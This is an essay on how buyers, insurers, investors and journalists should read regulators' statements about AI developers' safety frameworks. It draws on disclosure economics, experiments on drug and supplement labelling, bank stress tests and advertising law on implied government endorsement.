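*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a hopeful answer to this question. In its example, a seller has a closed box that may hold up to 100 apples. He knows the number and cannot lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she assumes the box is empty. Every seller with something in the box therefore does best to state the true number.

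The same reasoning applies to the wording of a developer's announcement. A company that says "the AI Office has received our framework" would presumably have preferred to say "the AI Office found our framework adequate", so a reader may infer that receipt is the most favourable thing the company can truthfully claim.

Grossman's result rests on strong assumptions: the seller cannot lie, buyers can check his claim afterwards at no cost, and they know that he knows the quality. A count of apples meets these conditions, but a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy" does not, because no third party can easily verify it. OpenAI's undertaking to hold a model back until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" is more like the second claim than the first.

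In Grossman's model, when quality is too costly to verify, the seller offers a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers infer lower quality if the seller offers less than full cover. This could work for ordinary faults in AI products, but it works badly for the severe risks that safety frameworks address. The damage might exceed everything the developer owns, and the warranty would then be worth little.

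Milgrom's model is closer to a company's publicity page. A salesman may withhold any fact about his product but cannot misstate one. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes the missing facts are very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes that any fact he left out is no more favourable than the least favourable one he reported. A reader of a developer's website can use the same rule. If the page quotes three officials and the least enthusiastic merely "welcomes the dialogue", the reader should assume that no unquoted official was more enthusiastic than that.

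These models fail when a company may have nothing to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, but he is also silent when the results are inconclusive, so buyers can't be sure from his silence that the product is poor.

Developers are often in this seller's position, because the AI Office need not reply to them. Suppose officials reply to half of all frameworks and are as accurate as the strict regulator, and developers publish only favourable replies. If a developer publishes nothing, a reader's belief should fall from 50% to about 37%. It would fall to about 11% if everyone knew that officials always replied. A public record of which companies had received a reply would make it much harder for developers to hide a bad one, even if the replies themselves stayed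 confidential.

### Why an honest reviewer may still reveal little

Reviewers also choose what to reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that learns what sellers know about their own quality and then decides how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

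Some familiar labels work in a similar way. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass-or-fail certifiers, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the amount of energy it uses and the expected cost. A customer can't tell from the Energy Star which of two refrigerators with the label will cost less to run.

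Lizzeri's result assumes a certifier that wants to make money, so it applies more to private auditors than to the AI Office. It also depends on whether producers can choose how good to make their products. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when they can, the certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to improve. AI developers plainly have that choice. If the certifier reported only a "pass", a developer that had only just met the standard would have no reason to do better.

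*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the most useful of these results for reading an audit. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible, and the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) but must report the full outcome honestly.

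If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 defendants in 100. He gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then knows that a defendant it points to has a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, half of them innocent, even though nobody has lied to her and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

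A developer that can pick a lenient auditor has some of the prosecutor's power, even if it cannot dictate the findings. The judge can best protect herself by demanding stronger evidence. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 80% likely, then by the same calculation the prosecutor could get only about 11% of innocent defendants convicted, and he would have to order a much more accurate investigation. Large customers and insurers could put similar pressure on developers by refusing to accept audits that a company with poor safety practices would probably pass.

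Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide the outcome once he has it. He must also choose the investigation in advance, and *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same example to examine when a sender benefits from being able to commit in this way. The Illinois rules partly fit these conditions, because they make developers publish their audit results, but the White House accord does not. A reader of a favourable audit published under the accord therefore has to allow for both the choice of auditor and the possibility that worse reports exist.

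A regulator with no commercial motive may also keep its findings vague. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) model a regulator that knows how much capital each bank is likely to have and wants to minimise losses across the banking system. Banks can insure one another against bad luck, but if everyone learns exactly which banks are weak, nobody will insure the weak ones. In the basic version of the model, the regulator does not need to disclose anything when banks on average have enough capital.

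In bad times, the regulator has to disclose something or the insurance market will fail. Its best policy is to give a high score to all the strong banks and some of the weak ones, so that the group has just enough capital on average. Suppose a bank needs 10 units of capital, and three banks have 13, 7 and 5. The regulator can give a high score to the banks with 13 and 7, because their average is 10, and a low score to the bank with 5. The high score is accurate about the group's average capital, but it doesn't mean that each bank in the group is strong.

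When banks know their own condition, a very strong bank may refuse to share risks with a group whose average is too low, so the regulator usually has to sort banks into several groups and reveal more than it otherwise would.

The comparison with AI is limited because weak banks in the banking model gain from sharing risks with strong ones, while a dangerous AI system does not become less dangerous when its developer appears on the same list as a careful one. AI regulators may also have other reasons to be vague, such as not wanting to show attackers where a company's security is poor. Still, the banking model shows that an official can publish an imprecise favourable grade in good faith, so even a reader who trusts the official completely still needs to ask how wide a range of companies could have received it.

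### What different readers can do with a statement

Buyers, insurers, investors and journalists need different things from the same statement. A buyer deciding whether to use a product needs evidence about that product as the company sells it. An insurer can work with an uncertain figure if the premium reflects the uncertainty, but has to be careful not to count one official judgement several times across customers who all use the same model. For an investor, a non-objection may be good evidence on the question that matters most, such as whether an authority will block a merger. A journalist mainly has to avoid claiming more than the authority did.

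| Type of statement | What follows | What does not follow | Next question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, filing or hosted policy | The company signed, filed or answered | That its framework is good, or that it follows the framework | Does the authority ever refuse to list a company? (journalists) |
| Adequacy opinion on a code | Following the code is a suitable route to compliance | That any particular signatory follows it | What evidence shows that this company carries out the code's steps? (buyers) |
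| Published test results | One version of the model got these scores on these tasks | That the framework is good, or that the model lacks untested abilities | Is the version on sale the one that officials tested, with the same safeguards? (buyers) |
| Non-objection | The authority does not intend to oppose this step, on the question it considered | That the step is safe, or that the authority will not sue over something else | What did officials examine, and how often have they objected? (investors) |
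| Limited assurance | An examiner made the stated checks and found nothing against the claim | That a fuller search would find nothing | Which records did the examiner inspect, and which did she take on trust? (insurers) |
| Approval | The authority found that a product or document met a legal standard | That the risk is zero, or that later versions meet the standard | What conditions apply, and has anything important changed since? (insurers) |
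| Request for information | Officials want documents or answers | That the company broke a rule | Did other companies receive the same request? (investors) |
| Public criticism | The authority sees a fault in the matter it names, which is often strong evidence on that matter | That the rest of the framework is bad, or that a court would agree | Has the company changed anything, and has the authority checked the change? (journalists) |
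| Silence | Very little, unless the authority usually speaks up about problems | That officials are satisfied, or have read the framework | Has the authority ever criticised a framework in public? (all four) |
| Favourable quotation in a developer's publicity | At best, an official said at least this much | That other officials, or the rest of the same document, were as favourable | Where is the full text, and who else commented? (journalists) |

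## How do readers and markets in fact interpret official statements?

Many people read more into an official statement than it says, and disclaimers don't reliably correct this. The best evidence comes from studies of medicines, food supplements, news headlines and banks. None of these studies involved statements about AI safety frameworks, so applying their results to AI takes some judgement.

### What people take approval to mean

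In 2011 two American doctors, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, published an online trial with about 3,000 adults on what people believe about drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Approval generally means that the agency thinks a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, but 39% of participants believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*). A substantial share also thought that approved drugs have no serious side effects (Global Family Doctor, *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*).

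Schwartz and Woloshin also tried to correct these beliefs. In one part of the trial, participants chose between two drugs with the same benefits and harms, one approved by the FDA that year and the other eight years earlier. Among participants given no explanation, 66% chose the newer drug, compared with 47% of those who read that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more patients have used a new drug, according to slides published by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body. Explanations that gave only the facts worked as well as those that also gave advice.

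These choices were hypothetical, as Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes, and a real patient would usually have a doctor to ask. Cherla, at the London School of Economics, found a similar effect when participants learned that the FDA had based an approval on an unvalidated substitute measure rather than a proven benefit to patients. This information changed their choices by 14.6 percentage points.

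The 39% figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because Americans have lived with drug approval for generations and few have heard of the AI Office. Unfamiliarity could make people more cautious, or it could lead them to guess what an official statement means from its tone. I think guessing is more likely when a company chooses which words to quote.

People also misjudge who wrote official-looking documents. Manufacturers write drug labels, and the FDA reviews and approves them. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) observes that many doctors and patients assume the FDA writes them. When the FDA approved a larger dose of Aricept, a dementia drug, the label did not tell doctors that the agency's own medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against approval. Readers can probably make the same mistake about a company's safety policy on a government website, which officials may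 not have checked at all.

### The word "breakthrough"

Since 2012 the FDA has been able to call a drug a "breakthrough therapy" when preliminary evidence suggests it may be much better than existing treatments. The manufacturer then gets more help from officials and a faster review. In everyday English, a breakthrough is a highly significant or definitive advance, as Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015) points out, so the term implies far more than the evidence supports.

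Tamar Krishnamurti and three colleagues, including Schwartz and Woloshin, measured the effect in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). According to the trial's registry entry, *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, 458 people each saw one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug. One gave only the facts, one added "promising", one added "breakthrough", and two added "breakthrough" with differently worded warnings.

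About 25% of participants who saw a drug described as "breakthrough" or "promising" thought it was very effective, compared with 11% of those who saw only the facts, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Breakthrough' talk in FDA press releases could unfairly sway consumers*. Up to 60% of those who saw one of these words called the evidence strong, compared with 43% of those who saw only the facts.

Participants also chose between two drugs for a potentially deadly condition. The researchers called one a "breakthrough" and described the other as meeting the criteria for that designation. The two descriptions mean the same thing, but LabMedica reports that 92% chose the "breakthrough". Krishnamurti told Reuters (2015) that simple, clearly worded disclosures can reduce some of these errors. The editorial published with the trial urged Congress and the FDA to stop using such terms.

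This trial is probably the closest of the medical studies to the European Commission's promise of "increased trust" in companies that adhere to its Code. Both phrases describe how officials will treat a company but sound like a judgment of its product. The trial also suggests that a regulator cannot keep a favorable term from misleading readers just by defining it elsewhere.

Professional readers made the same mistake. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, surveyed 226 American pharmacists, most of them with postgraduate training. About 67% knew that a breakthrough designation requires only preliminary evidence, yet 63% were fairly or very certain that an approved "breakthrough" drug was a major advance over existing treatments. At least 29% must therefore have known about the evidence requirement and still been confident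 that the drug was a major advance. When asked to choose between a "breakthrough" drug and one described by the official definition, 88.5% chose the "breakthrough" drug.

Only 9.6% of the pharmacists Herink and colleagues contacted took part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. But the survey is a reason not to assume that corporate buyers will read carefully because they are experts. A hospital's head of procurement may know what a signature on the EU Code means and still feel reassured by it.

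### Do disclaimers work?

American companies can sell food supplements with vague health claims that the FDA has not approved, provided the packet carries a notice that begins, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." An AI regulator that wanted to stop companies from exaggerating its views might well draft a similar notice.

Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* describes a *Health Affairs* review of 11 studies on the disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated a supplement. Consumers either failed to notice the disclaimer or said it did not change their view. In randomised tests, people thought much the same of a product with or without it. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it had not. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly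 believed that a government agency must approve products such as weight-loss supplements for effectiveness before they go on sale.

According to MM+M, many consumers dismissed the notice as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". The same review found that FDA approval made people think a product was safer. Consumers therefore responded to the agency's approval but gave little weight to its statement that it had no finding to report. This difference would benefit a developer who quoted an official's praise and put the official's disclaimer in small print.

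The notice's position may be part of the problem. *A content analysis of marketing on the packages of dietary supplements* (Hua, Granger and colleagues, 2021) examined weight-loss and muscle-building products and found no FDA disclaimer or warning on the front of any package. Products with these notices also carried more marketing claims on average.

Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, tested how people interpret a label with a claim on the front and its caveat on the back. They randomly assigned 2,239 American adults to one of four fish oil labels. One label had no health claim. Another had the sentence "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front, with smaller type on the back explaining that the research was supportive but not conclusive. Large trials have found that fish oil does not prevent heart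 attacks.

Among people who saw the label without a claim, 53.9% thought the product would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack. The qualified claim raised that to 60.3%, nearly as high as the 62.5% for the unqualified claim "supports heart health". The experiment had no version with the caveat on the front, so it cannot show how much putting it on the back mattered. Some participants may have read the caveat and found "supportive, but not conclusive" encouraging.

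Prior knowledge mattered too. The labels made no significant difference to people who already took fish oil. Among people who did not, "supports heart health" raised the share who believed fish oil protects against heart attacks from 43.3% to 56.0%. Assadourian and colleagues then made up a supplement, Viadin H, and tested labels for it on another 2,164 people. When the label mentioned the heart, about 40% thought the supplement would reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with about 20% when it mentioned the brain or cognition.

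Most people know much less about AI safety frameworks than about fish oil, so they are more like the participants who read about Viadin H. But the participants were rating a label for a survey, without having to spend money. A company negotiating a large AI contract has reason to read an official statement closely, and can afford a lawyer to do it.

Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reached the broadest negative conclusion. They found no evidence that compulsory disclaimers benefit consumers, and argued that telling people to avoid something often has the opposite effect. Their conclusion seems too sweeping to apply to official statements in general, because a short explanation moved 19 people in 100 away from the newer drug in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial.

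The explanation about new drugs described what might go wrong, and people read it just before making a relevant decision. The supplement notice states what an agency has not done, in the same words on thousands of packets, and doesn't explain why that matters. Unfortunately, the EU Code's warning that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" is much more like the supplement notice. A sentence such as "a company can follow this Code and still release a dangerous model" would give a customer a specific risk to consider.

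### Would grades be clearer?

The FDA has tested whether people understand letter grades better than written qualifications. In its *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, 7,440 people each saw one of 124 versions of a product label online. Some versions described the strength of the evidence behind a health claim in words. Others gave it a grade from A to D, introduced by the phrase "FDA says that the science behind this claim is". Participants rated the evidence from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong).

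People distinguished weak evidence from strong better with grades than with the agency's existing written disclaimers. For supplements, their ratings differed clearly at every step from A to D when they saw grades, but did not differ significantly between levels A and B when they saw the disclaimers. Grades also made people less likely to assume that a product would prevent diseases the claim didn't mention. This is relevant to AI because a reader may take a good mark for cybersecurity as a good mark for everything.

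A favourable grade could make a claim look better than no grade at all. In FDA results on supplements, a B raised ratings of the evidence by about half a point compared with the same claim without qualification. The B was meant to warn people that the evidence fell short of the highest standard, but many apparently saw it as a good mark from a government agency.

The C grade on foods lowered people's rating of the evidence by 1.22 points, yet raised by 0.54 points their rating of how likely the food was to reduce the risk of disease. People may have read any grade as a sign that officials had taken the claim seriously, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The agency concluded that none of its schemes was entirely effective.

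An AI regulator that gave a framework a B for its halting conditions could expect some customers to treat the grade as a recommendation. It would do better to describe each level in words, such as "the framework names conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development". Even then, it should check how people interpret the middle levels, because participants in the FDA's experiment misread the middle grades.

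### What people infer from an unmarked item

An official statement may affect how people see companies it doesn't mention. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied a similar effect with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. If fact-checkers put warnings on some false stories, readers may assume that the stories without warnings have been checked and found true.

In their first study, 5,271 American participants each rated 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings. For others, half of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed the story. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. When other headlines carried warnings, the perceived accuracy of false headlines without one rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542.

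These changes are small and do not mean that readers believe every unmarked story. But the unintended rise in belief in unmarked stories was about a third as large as the warnings' intended effect. Of the people the researchers asked, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines.

Pennycook and colleagues used a much more obvious stamp, the word "FALSE" in red, in a second study of 1,568 people who were willing to share political news. Participants who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Participants who saw stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones, but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

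The participants had reason to believe a headline that carried no stamp. Each of them saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones carried a stamp, so 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. The missing stamp misled people about the four false headlines that had no stamp.

Other participants also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the true headlines. That left four true and four false headlines unmarked, so the lack of a stamp was no longer evidence either way. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. These participants were just as wary of the headlines marked "FALSE" as those who saw only "FALSE" stamps.

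The wider evidence on warnings is more mixed. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) reports that some researchers found warnings on individual items had no effect, while others found they backfired. It also describes a study that directly compared two kinds of warning on headlines about Donald Trump. Correcting particular false headlines did no harm, but a general warning about misinformation made people doubt true headlines too.

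This suggests that an AI regulator who criticised two developers by name could improve the reputation of the other ten without having read their frameworks. I expect the effect to be stronger than with headlines, because readers know that fact-checkers cannot check the whole internet, whereas a regulator could plausibly have read a dozen documents. The remedy in the second study also carries over quite well. A regulator could publish the status of every framework it receives, such as "not yet read", "read, no published finding" or "read, changes requested".

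### Do investors read more carefully?

Investors lose money when they misread official statements, and many employ analysts to avoid misreading them. American banks are a useful comparison because their regulators comment publicly on plans the banks write themselves.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review the plans and publish their findings in letters to the largest banks.

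The letters use two terms with fixed meanings. A "deficiency" is a weakness that both agencies agree could undermine the plan. The bank must correct it and resubmit the plan, and if it doesn't, the agencies can impose tougher capital rules or limit its business. A "shortcoming" is a weakness that raises questions about whether the plan would work, but that the agencies have not jointly found to be a deficiency.

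In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found that the resolution plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, were not credible. Only the FDIC reached that conclusion about Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve reached it about Morgan Stanley's. In 2024 the FDIC found a deficiency in Citigroup's plan, while the Federal Reserve found a shortcoming, which is less serious. The official label was "shortcoming" because both agencies must agree to call a problem a deficiency. An investor who read only the label would not have known that the FDIC considered the problem more serious.

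Economists use event studies to measure how investors react to news such as a regulator's statement. They estimate how much a share would have moved that day given the movement of the whole market, and treat the difference between the actual and estimated movements, called the abnormal return, as the reaction to the news. The method works poorly when other news arrives at the same time. JPMorgan's shares rose on the day of the 2016 letters, but the bank also published better-than-expected quarterly results that day, so the rise is not good evidence that investors liked the letter.

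In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina compared banks subject to the living-will rules with a weighted mix of similar firms and estimated that the rules raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points. They interpreted this as a sign that investors expected less government rescue money. But the estimate concerns the requirement to write a plan and doesn't show how investors interpret the words "shortcoming" and "deficiency".

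Stress tests give clearer evidence on how investors use official findings. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks against a deeper recession and published how much extra capital each would need. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014) that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares fell further when a bank's shortfall was larger than the researchers thought investors had expected.

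Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner studied later stress tests in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017). They measured the size of each abnormal return regardless of its direction, because an ordinary average can hide a reaction when rises at some banks cancel out falls at others. They found larger movements and more trading when the results came out. The reaction was stronger for riskier and more indebted banks.

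The investors in these studies seem to have interpreted official findings fairly well and to have used the numbers most. That is encouraging for AI authorities that publish test scores, such as AISI and its American counterpart. But the comparison is limited, because bank share prices move every few seconds and bank capital is measured in dollars. A comment on Google's safety framework might not show up in its share price at all, because the company has so many other businesses.

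Share prices also reflect expected profit rather than safety. If a regulator found a serious flaw in a framework but had no power to fine the company, the share price might not move even if investors fully understood the finding. A steady share price is therefore poor evidence that a criticism was unimportant to the public.

### Do AI buyers and insurers use official statements?

An article in Raconteur, a British business magazine, advises companies to consider AISI's test results when choosing an AI supplier. It says firms in finance, health care and law can no longer leave security to "trusted vendors". This is evidence of what a business journalist thinks buyers should do, but the article does not name a buyer who has done it.

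The trade press article wrongly describes AISI as a "standards body", but it correctly explains that AISI's findings are nonbinding, and it reports that every model AISI tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks. A manager who read to the end would probably not conclude that AISI had certified anything.

Documents used in financial decisions would provide stronger evidence. A public tender might award points for signing the EU Code, or an insurer might ask on its application form whether AISI had tested the model and charge less if it had. The premium would have to change with the answer to show that the insurer relies on it, because the question alone would show only that the insurer collects the information.

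### Wording that reduces misreading

The change in wording that the experiments best support is explaining a limitation in terms of what could happen to the reader, in the same place as the favourable finding. Schwartz and Woloshin's explanations worked when they were brief and neutral. In their 2013 article, they describe a one-page "Drug Facts Box" that gives the chance of each benefit and side effect with and without the drug. They report that, in national randomised trials, most consumers understood the box and made better decisions with it. They also disclosed a conflict of interest as shareholders in Informulary, a company they had founded, so trials by other teams would be useful.

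The box takes its data mainly from the FDA's reviews, which are public but often run to hundreds of pages and have weak summaries. AISI and CAISI could gather their scattered caveats into a short table at the top of each report, listing the version tested, the main results, and the conditions under which they might not hold.

Stating the scope of an examination, as some AI evaluators already do, should also help, though the support for this is less direct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra and had received only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio followed AEF-1, a voluntary standard for disclosing test conditions, which advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A customer can understand "four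 days out of a recommended 20" without training in biology.

Grades are useful when they distinguish bad results from good ones, but the FDA's experiment is a reason to avoid letter grades on their own. The bank letters suggest a better approach, in which each term has a published definition and a known consequence. It is unclear whether ordinary customers would understand those terms as well as bankers do.

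None of these experiments tested an expiry date. The argument for one is practical, since an old statement stays on a company's website unless someone has a reason to take it down. An expiry date would also let a journalist see at once that a statement was out of date. It could mislead readers who assumed that a statement was accurate until that date, so a statement ought to also lapse as soon as the framework changes.

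A regulator that followed this advice might write something like this:

*We read version 3 of the company's framework in March 2027. It names conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. We did not test the company's models or check whether it follows the framework, so its models could still be dangerous. This statement lapses when the framework changes, and on 31 March 2028 at the latest.*

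A company could still quote the first half of the second sentence and leave out the rest. The regulator can make that harder by putting the limitation in the same sentence as the finding, as that sentence does, and by avoiding words such as "trust", "robust" and "welcome", which a publicity department can quote on their own.

The regulator could also test the text before publishing it, as the FDA did with its labels. A few hundred procurement managers, insurance underwriters and members of the public could each read one of several versions and then say whether the regulator has found the company's models to be safe. If many readers of a version answered yes, the regulator would know to revise it.

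## May a developer say publicly that a regulator has reviewed its framework?

A developer may generally say that a regulator has reviewed its framework if the statement is true and readers won't mistake it for approval. The second condition is harder to meet because many readers will take "reviewed" to mean "approved", and advertising law in the United States, the European Union and Britain covers the impression a statement leaves as well as its literal meaning.

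### When a true statement misleads

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. For example, a developer's product page might truthfully say "US government scientists tested our model" when the scientists had found serious weaknesses in its safeguards. That statement could be deceptive if customers took it to mean that the model had done well.

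In guidance on medical device labels, the FDA warned that ambiguity or misdirection can create a false impression as easily as a false statement can. It added that a label that omits relevant facts may be as deceptive as one with extravagant claims.

The FTC has used section 5 against companies that falsely claimed to take part in an official scheme. Under Safe Harbor, American companies certified to the Commerce Department each year that they were protecting Europeans' personal data, and the department published their names. In January 2014 the FTC settled with twelve companies that still claimed to take part after their certifications had lapsed. The settlements barred such claims in future but imposed no fines. A developer that withdrew from the EU Code but still called itself a "signatory" on its website would be in much the same position.

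Since 2024, an FTC rule has also banned material misrepresentations of government endorsement, direct or implied, and the FTC can seek penalties for a first breach. The rule's definition of government mentions only American bodies, so it more clearly covers a false claim about CAISI than one about the AI Office.

### Europe's list of banned claims

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar general rule, under which a presentation can be misleading even if every fact in it is correct. Annex I also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a company or product when it has not. An authority doesn't need to show that such a claim was likely to change anybody's decision.

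Two other items on the list could apply to the EU's AI Code. A company may not falsely claim that it has signed a code of conduct or that a public body has endorsed one. A developer could probably defend the phrase "a code the European Commission found adequate", but it could not defend saying that the Commission had given the Code general validity, because the Commission has not done so.

Britain kept the same bans after leaving the EU, and they are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce them without going to court and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

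Both lists protect consumers, but many of the largest buyers of frontier AI are businesses. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* (2026). European rules on advertising between businesses forbid misleading claims but have no list of automatically banned claims, so a hospital that relied on a false claim of approval would have to show that the claim was misleading. It could also sue under its contract or for misrepresentation.

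### Why some fields have a specific rule

Under general advertising law, a regulator has to argue case by case about what impression a claim gives. In several fields, legislators or agencies have settled that question in advance because an official procedure looks so much like approval.

Many medical devices reach the American market through premarket notification. The manufacturer tells the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, and may sell it if the agency agrees. Under *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, that decision does not "in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that gives the impression that its device is officially approved because it complied with this procedure is misbranding the device, which makes it unlawful to sell. The FDA does approve the riskiest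 devices through a more demanding procedure, and a patient who hears that the agency has "cleared" a heart monitor is unlikely to know which procedure it went through.

Manufacturers must also register the places where they make devices, and the FDA may give each one a number. *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids companies to use this number to suggest approval. *Misbranding by reference to filing or to statement number* has the same rule for a form that cosmetics companies file. These two rules cover the situations closest to a company telling customers that it has sent its framework to the AI Office, since in each case officials have received paperwork but need not have judged it. China's internet regulator attaches a similar warning to its lists of filed algorithms.

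The rule on pesticides is stricter, because it applies even after an official decision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examines a pesticide's risks before registering it for sale. Yet the Code of Federal Regulations forbids a label from implying, even indirectly, that a federal agency recommends or endorses the product. It also forbids true statements that give a false impression, and claims that the pesticide is safe. *Pesticide Labeling Questions & Answers* answers a question about an advertisement that had the word "Safe" at the bottom and promoted a pest control service using a registered product. The EPA replied that it had generally not allowed that word on labels because it considered it false or misleading.

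The EPA allows a pesticide to be sold because it expects people to follow the instructions. A customer who took registration as a recommendation might use the product less carefully, so a rule against claiming EPA endorsement also helps prevent misuse. Similarly, a company that thought officials had endorsed an AI model's safeguards might give the model access to its payment systems with too little supervision.

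Perhaps the most useful rule for AI regulators to copy is from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A firm must not claim, "expressly or by implication", that the FCA has approved or endorsed any aspect of its affairs. The rule covers statements to the public and to individual clients, and extends to business that the FCA does not regulate. Its stated purpose is to prevent clients from being misled about how much the FCA has approved. Firms may still explain fairly that they are authorised, which customers often need to know, but customers may mistake permission to do business for a good opinion of a particular investment.

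The FCA allows a firm to mention approval of a specific aspect of its affairs if the FCA has given that approval expressly and in writing. According to FCA guidance, the approval must be in writing so that its scope is clear. Under this rule, a firm could not cite a friendly remark at a meeting as FCA approval of its controls. The PRA, which supervises British banks and insurers, had a nearly identical rule in 2015.

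Professional customers have some protection too. In *Statements about authorisation and regulation by the appropriate regulator*, the FCA warns that misleading even the most sophisticated type of client can breach its principles, amount to an offence or lead to a private claim for misrepresentation.

### The warning on every prospectus

Under American securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reads a company's document carefully but does not approve what the company sells. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must register them with the SEC and publish information about its business. In *Gilligan Will Co v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1959), a federal appeals court described this registration of information as the main way the Securities Act of 1933 protects investors. A company with very poor prospects may therefore sell its shares if it describes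 those prospects honestly.

Investors could easily think that "registered with the SEC" means more than it does. Under Section 23 of the Act (*Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code), neither the filing of a registration statement, nor its taking effect, nor the absence of an SEC order to stop the sale counts as a finding that the statement is accurate or that the SEC has "passed upon the merits" of the shares. Telling a prospective buyer otherwise is unlawful.

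The front of every prospectus must also carry a notice that neither the SEC nor any state regulator has approved the securities or judged whether the document is accurate, and that it is a criminal offence to claim otherwise. The ban on such claims applies even to what a salesman tells a customer by telephone, whether or not the customer has read the notice. Without the ban, the notice might be no more effective than the small print on a packet of food supplements.

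The equivalent rule for many bonds, *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code's chapter on trust indentures, also covers a regulator's silence. A seller may not suggest that any "action or failure to act" by the SEC means the agency has approved the bond. An AI version of this rule would bar a developer from advertising that the AI Office had raised no objection.

California's law has no such provision. Its section on developers' reporting duties lacks a disclaimer that officials' receipt of the documents does not constitute approval. A single sentence modelled on the medical device rules would fill this gap with almost no downside. It would need an exception like the FCA's, so that a company could report a written finding that a regulator had actually made.

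### California's ban on misleading statements about risk

SB 53 restricts what developers may say about risk, but these restrictions do not mention regulators. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

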